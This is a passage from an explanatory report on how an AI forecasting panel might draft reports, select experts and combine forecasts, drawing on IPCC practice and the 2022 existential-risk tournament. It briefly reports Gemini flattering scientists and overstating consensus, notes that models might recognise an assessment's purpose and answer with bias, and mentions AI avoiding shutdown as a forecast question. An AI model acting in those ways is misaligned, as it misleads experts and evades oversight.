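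The scientists' most important corrections were about how certain the science was. Gemini's draft included the claim that there was "full scientific consensus" that the currents were weakening, which the scientists contradicted. They also lowered the confidence level from "medium" to "low" for the finding that humans had caused a weakening. The draft had left out evidence that the currents had been more stable than previously thought. Such mistakes are particularly serious for a consensus body, whose main job is to report accurately how far experts agree.

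In a survey afterwards, eight of the 13 scientists said they had noticed Gemini telling people what they wanted to hear. Nine trusted it partially and four did not trust it at all. They still found it useful, and eight thought the report was a solid basis that needed only minor polishing. The scientists co-wrote the study with staff at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence. Newer AI models might save more time or make fewer mistakes.

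Even a large saving in writing time would not make the IPCC fast. Its 2021 physical science report took about four years from the approval of the outline to publication. If writing took up half of that time and AI made it three times as fast, writing would take eight months instead of two years, and the whole report would take two years and eight months. Reviewers would still need time to read the drafts, and governments would have to agree on the summary and the timetable.

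The UN panel on AI already works quickly, so its yearly report would gain more from closer review than from an even earlier deadline. Buck and colleagues suggest that AI could let experts spend more of their time on review and less on drafting.

Jackson and colleagues discuss replacing human experts with AI models when estimating risks, but warn that these models share the technology they would be assessing. More capable models might recognise what the exercise is for and give biased answers. A panel that used Gemini to draft a forecast of AI's progress would also rely on a product of Google, one of the companies whose future it was forecasting.

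## How should experts be chosen and their forecasts combined?

A panel that uses human forecasters has to choose them and combine their answers into something a ministry can use. Both choices affect the result. In the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, for example, the economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress was 3.5 per cent a year, and the AI experts' was 5.3. Even if no individual forecast changed, a panel of mostly economists would report a figure closer to 3.5 per cent, and a panel of mostly AI experts one closer to 5.3.

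### Specialists and superforecasters

Over many years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from political experts on questions such as whether inflation would rise or war would break out in Korea. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple extrapolation, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said the main finding was that the experts were seriously overconfident.

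From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how one group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers worldwide. Tetlock and the project's other researchers found that a few of these volunteers were consistently much more accurate than the rest, and called them superforecasters. Most questions had answers within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, so the contest measured short-range forecasting skill.

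The common summary that "amateurs beat experts" goes too far. A commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* objects that the researchers in the study usually cited for it combined the amateurs' forecasts with a purpose-built algorithm, but took the experts' from a prediction market with little trading. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. Practised amateurs on Metaculus appear to have beaten disease-modelling specialists on several questions about COVID-19, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*. But *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of the field, cites many studies in which experts forecast better than novices.

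The most relevant evidence for a panel on AI covers much longer periods. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Perhaps the spread of nuclear weapons depends more on technical facts that specialists know, such as a country's progress in enriching uranium. If so, specialists might have an edge in predicting what AI will be able to do, and a smaller one in predicting how voters and companies will respond.

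### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute brought experts and superforecasters together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate change or catastrophic risk in general.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the four stages in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. At every stage participants could change their forecasts and had to give reasons. They wrote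 more than five million words and could win money for persuading others.

It made little difference to how far apart the groups were:

| Median chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 alive | 0.07% | 0.5% |
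| A natural cause, such as an asteroid, does so | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Karger draws attention to the last row. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids have struck the Earth, and the two groups of forecasters agreed where such a record existed. The experts were therefore not simply more pessimistic about everything.

Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI", which the organisers defined by four tests, in 2060, and the median AI expert expected it in 2046. As participants discussed their forecasts over the tournament, the spread of answers shrank by 38 per cent among superforecasters and grew by 35 per cent among AI experts. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have produced the increase among AI experts.

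Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that this was because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier to get away with when nobody will check the answer for decades. They support this with their finding that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

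Participants blamed the tournament's format. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* described waiting more than a week for replies, and one had forgotten the original reasoning by then. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster unusually worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. One commenter pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

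Some answers also contradicted each other. In a survey after the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 15 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070, but only a 5 per cent chance that it would do so by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The superforecasters made the same mistake, with 3.8 and 3 per cent. Before publishing, a panel could ask its members such pairs of questions and send back inconsistent answers.

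### Scoring the forecasts

By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
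| Its score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, its simplest form is

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The Olympiad result happened, so the experts' 8.6 per cent scores (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent scores 0.95. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. One question shows very little, because unlikely things sometimes happen, so researchers average the scores over many.

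Because the score squares the error, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance. Reporting 70 per cent gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100 per cent gives 0.30, and hedging at 50 per cent gives 0.25.

The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but they lost this advantage on other topics. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a wide margin, and the experts' error was again larger. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made them more accurate on AI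 but less accurate on green technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between groups of participants did. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But the median did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. A panel should publish the forecast from such a rule next to its own, so readers can see what the experts' judgement added.

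The check also found no link between short-range accuracy and views on long-term risks, with the most accurate quarter of participants neither more nor less worried about 2100 than the others. A government therefore has no easy way to decide whom to believe. Older records don't help much, because people who made long-range forecasts in the past rarely attached probabilities to them, according to *How feasible is long range forecasting*. The tournament's next large batch of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and AI experts at 9 per cent.

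For questions that nobody can check yet, the organisers asked participants to predict what the others would say and rewarded the most accurate. Those who did well gave lower estimates of the risks. Among the AI experts, the best fifth put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all the AI experts. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this. That fifth was five people, and the superforecasters got their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with one another for years. The method also seems ill-suited to a panel looking for independent opinions, because it rewards people for guessing the group's.

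### Who should write, review or give evidence

Most official bodies select experts by credentials, such as publications and senior posts. Credentials are easy to check, and they let rejected candidates see why they were turned down, but they are weak evidence of forecasting skill. The tournament's organisers also used credentials, with analysts sorting applicants by publications and work history, and McCluskey still found the AI expertise limited.

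Selecting people by their forecasting record addresses the problem of skill but creates others. Few economists or AI researchers have such a record, so the panel would lose many of the people who know the subject. A good record can also come from luck. If a thousand people guess ten coin tosses, one of them will probably get all ten right without any skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who raised a similar objection to a benchmark that tests several new AI forecasting systems every two weeks. The superforecaster expected that some system would eventually pass by chance.

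Choosing experts from many disciplines and regions makes a panel more legitimate and adds knowledge that a narrow group lacks, such as how firms in Kenya or Indonesia adopt software. It also leaves fewer seats for people who know the most advanced AI systems, many of whom work for a few companies. The IPCC's bureau makes similar trade-offs whenever it selects authors. A panel on AI could ease them by having specialists from many countries write the evidence chapters and a larger group, including people with tested forecasting records, supply the probabilities. If the panel printed the specialists' and the superforecasters' numbers side by side, nobody would have to decide in advance which group to trust.

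Company staff are the hardest case. An engineer at an AI company may know more about next year's models than any professor, but may also own shares whose price depends on what investors expect from those models. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges for the World Health Organization whether substances cause cancer, admits people in this position as "invited specialists". They can contribute their knowledge at the meeting, but they don't write the passages that interpret the cancer evidence or take part in the verdict.

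The same rule would suit forecasts of AI. Company staff would describe their internal results and answer questions, and other people would write the text and give the probabilities. Company staff could also review drafts if the panel published their comments and the replies, as the IPCC does, so that readers could see what a company had asked for and whether it got it. The drawback is that some of the best-informed people would not give probabilities. Under this rule, the UN panel members who work for large technology companies could only give evidence.

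For everyone else, the usual safeguard is disclosure. The US National Academies exclude people with a relevant financial conflict from their expert committees, unless they judge the conflict unavoidable and disclose it publicly. Confidential forms like the IPCC's seem too weak for a forecast that could move share prices. A public register could list experts' employers, shares, consulting fees, research grants and any large bets on AI's progress. It could give broad ranges instead of exact sums, so that it deters fewer volunteers.

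The register would have to cover forecasters as well as AI companies. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how people think superforecasters compare with AI. Charities that fund work on AI risk can also influence who takes part. Open Philanthropy paid for a 2023 follow-up to the tournament, and its staff were among those who recommended the participants worried about AI.

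### Weighting experts by test questions

A panel can weight its experts equally or give some more weight than others. The best-known way to set the weights, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, uses experts' answers to test questions asked alongside the real ones. The organisers already know the answers to the test questions or will soon learn them. For AI, a test question might be how many programmers American firms employed last spring, asked just before the statistics come out.

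For each question an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should fall below the low one 5 per cent of the time, above the high one 5 per cent of the time, and on either side of the middle equally often. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore see about one answer below the low value, nine on each side of the middle, and one above the high value. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would, by bad luck, fit this pattern as poorly as the expert did. Three invented experts show how sharply it falls:

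| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Bruno | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Chen | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

Chen's ranges were much too narrow, since 12 of the 20 answers fell outside them. Very wide ranges would avoid that but be uninformative, so Cooke weights each expert by the calibration score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Chen's weight would be practically zero however narrow the ranges were, and organisers usually drop anyone whose calibration falls below a set level.

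Cooke and Abigail Colson tested the method by holding back some of the test questions and checking how well the weighted experts answered them. The weighted answers usually beat a simple average, which is good evidence for using the method on questions that resemble the test. But organisers can only test people on questions whose answers are already known or soon will be, and the 2022 tournament found no link between accuracy on such questions and views about 2100. A person might estimate last year's employment very well and have no special insight into whether AI will automate research by 2040.

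The method could also damage a panel's legitimacy. If governments nominate experts and one expert's test scores result in a weight of zero, that expert's government will say that the panel used the test to silence it. A panel could avoid this by using score-based weights only for forecasts up to perhaps five years ahead, and by also publishing the equally weighted result.

### One pair of forecasts, two answers

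Suppose that two experts with equal weight give the chance that AI will double productivity growth by 2035, and one says 5 per cent and the other 50. The obvious combination is the average, 27.5 per cent. Another common method converts the probabilities to odds first:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

The odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053 and 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.23. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.23 ÷ 1.23, or about 19 per cent.

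Both methods are defensible. The average suits a reader who thinks that one of the two experts has the right picture but cannot tell which. The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks both forecasts are imperfect readings of the same evidence. The order of updating and combining also matters less with the geometric mean. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, it gives 31 per cent whether the forecasts are updated before or after they are combined. The ordinary average gives 38 per cent if they are updated first and 43 per cent if they are combined first.

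How experts are chosen and their forecasts combined matters more when the experts disagree more. In the 2023 follow-up to the tournament, the sceptics' final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, and the worried experts' was 20 per cent.

| Forecasts | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 50% | 27.5% | 19% |
| 0.38% and 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
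| 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% |

In the last row, the average is six times the geometric mean of the same two forecasts. The geometric mean gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain that something won't happen, and a single forecast of zero makes the result zero. The average gives more influence to whoever thinks the event most likely. A panel should commit to a method before seeing the forecasts, because otherwise it could pick the method that produces the conclusion it wants.

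Some forecasters push the combined figure further from 50 per cent. In a talk summarised by Long Now, Tetlock explained that if everyone puts the chance at about 66 per cent, the true chance is probably higher. This makes sense when people have different evidence, because each of them would be more confident after seeing what the others know. For example, a two-thirds chance is odds of 2 to 1, and squaring those odds gives 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The adjustment makes less sense for AI timelines, where many forecasters work from the same few METR charts and so don't each have separate evidence.

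When the risk is small, the wording of a question can matter more than all of this. A commenter on the tournament report noted that members of the public gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 50,000", than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experts would be less affected, but nobody had tested this. Wording should matter less for a question about growth, because the plausible answers are a few per cent and people have figures to compare them with.

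### How agreement left out the ice sheets

A panel can also combine its experts' forecasts by having them talk until they agree on a range, but that range can leave out a risk they don't know how to estimate. The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. Glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently begun to flow into the sea faster, but the scientists had no model they trusted to predict how far this could go, so they left any future acceleration out of the range. They said so beside the figures, adding that faster flow might contribute another 10 to 20 centimetres and that they couldn't rule out more. But the 2001 assessment's range had gone up to 88 centimetres, so anyone who looked only at the new range could conclude that the danger had shrunk.

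Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues, including the IPCC historian Agrawala, criticised this in *Science* later that year. Their article, *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the search for agreed numbers had played down the more extreme possibilities. Governments had by then accepted the basic science and next needed a fuller account of the uncertainty. The range looked precise partly because the authors had left out the question they knew least about.

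Oppenheimer and Cooke later joined a team led by Jonathan Bamber that asked 22 ice-sheet experts about future sea-level rise and weighted their answers using Cooke's method. Their 2019 study found that if the world warmed by 5°C, a rise of more than two metres by 2100 was within the 90 per cent range. The range is wide and based on judgement rather than measurement, but an engineer planning a flood barrier would want to know that it includes such a rise.

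Economic forecasts of AI have a similar gap when they rely on formulas like Acemoglu's, which leave out AI's effect on research. A panel that agreed only on what such formulas can calculate might publish a range of 0.1 to 2 percentage points of extra growth. Like the 59-centimetre figure, that range would look reassuring because it omitted an effect that is hard to calculate.

A summary that lists every expert's opinion is no use to a minister with a few minutes to read it, or to an official drafting a budget who needs one central figure. It can also do harm, because an official who wants to spend more, or less, will find an expert in the list who supports that. The IPCC could fairly say that in 2007, inventing a number for something it did not understand would have been worse than leaving it out.

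A short summary can still include extreme forecasts. In its 2021 summary, the IPCC gave a likely range of sea level rise for each emissions scenario, then added one sentence stating that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. A panel on AI might write: "Most of our economists expect growth of 2 to 3 per cent. A minority think that AI could automate research and push growth above 10 per cent, and we could not agree how likely this is." A treasury could use the first sentence for its baseline forecast and the second for a stress test.

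### Keeping disagreement in view

The simplest remedy for false consensus is to publish every forecast. Four times a year, the US Federal Reserve publishes a chart with one anonymous dot for each official's view of where interest rates should go. Newspapers mostly quote the median, but anyone can see whether the dots are bunched together or split into two groups, which an average would hide.

A panel can also record dissent in words. Under the IPCC's rules, if governments can't agree on a report, the panel explains the differing views and records them on request. But members might dissent to get attention, or because their government wants them to. Requiring each dissenter to give a number, a date and reasons would discourage that, since others could score the forecast later.

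The most demanding remedy is to have opposing sides name the evidence that would change their minds. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates of AI risk for 2100. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

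The arguments had little effect. The worried group moved from 25 to 20 per cent, and several members attributed this to the attention politicians had begun to give AI. The sceptics moved from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed. Forecasts also moved little in the tournament, and its format is a less convincing explanation for that when a small group moved so little after long discussions.

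One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told the interviewer that the sceptics saw about a 1 per cent chance of this, but that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it did not happen, the worried group would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues measured a question's value by how much its answer should narrow the gap between the two groups, averaged over both possible answers. This question would narrow it from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent.

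That result will disappoint anyone who hoped a few more years of evidence would settle the matter, but the exercise did show that the two groups disagreed mainly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90 per cent. For severe harm from AI at some point in the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30 per cent and the worried group 40. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that LEAP's experts and superforecasters were also fairly close in 2026 on a more modest danger, giving 62 and 70 per cent respectively for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

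Forecasters of economic growth should find it easier than forecasters of extinction to name evidence that would change their forecasts. Near-term economic effects were poor tests of views on extinction, but they bear directly on future growth. Moll and Imas's bet on American growth is one such test, but it runs until 2033. A panel could ask its members for smaller, earlier tests. For example, an economist could name the rate of productivity growth in 2028 that would make them double their forecast for 2035, and an AI researcher could name the rate that would make them halve theirs. The panel would then have to publish their answers before the 2028 figures came out.
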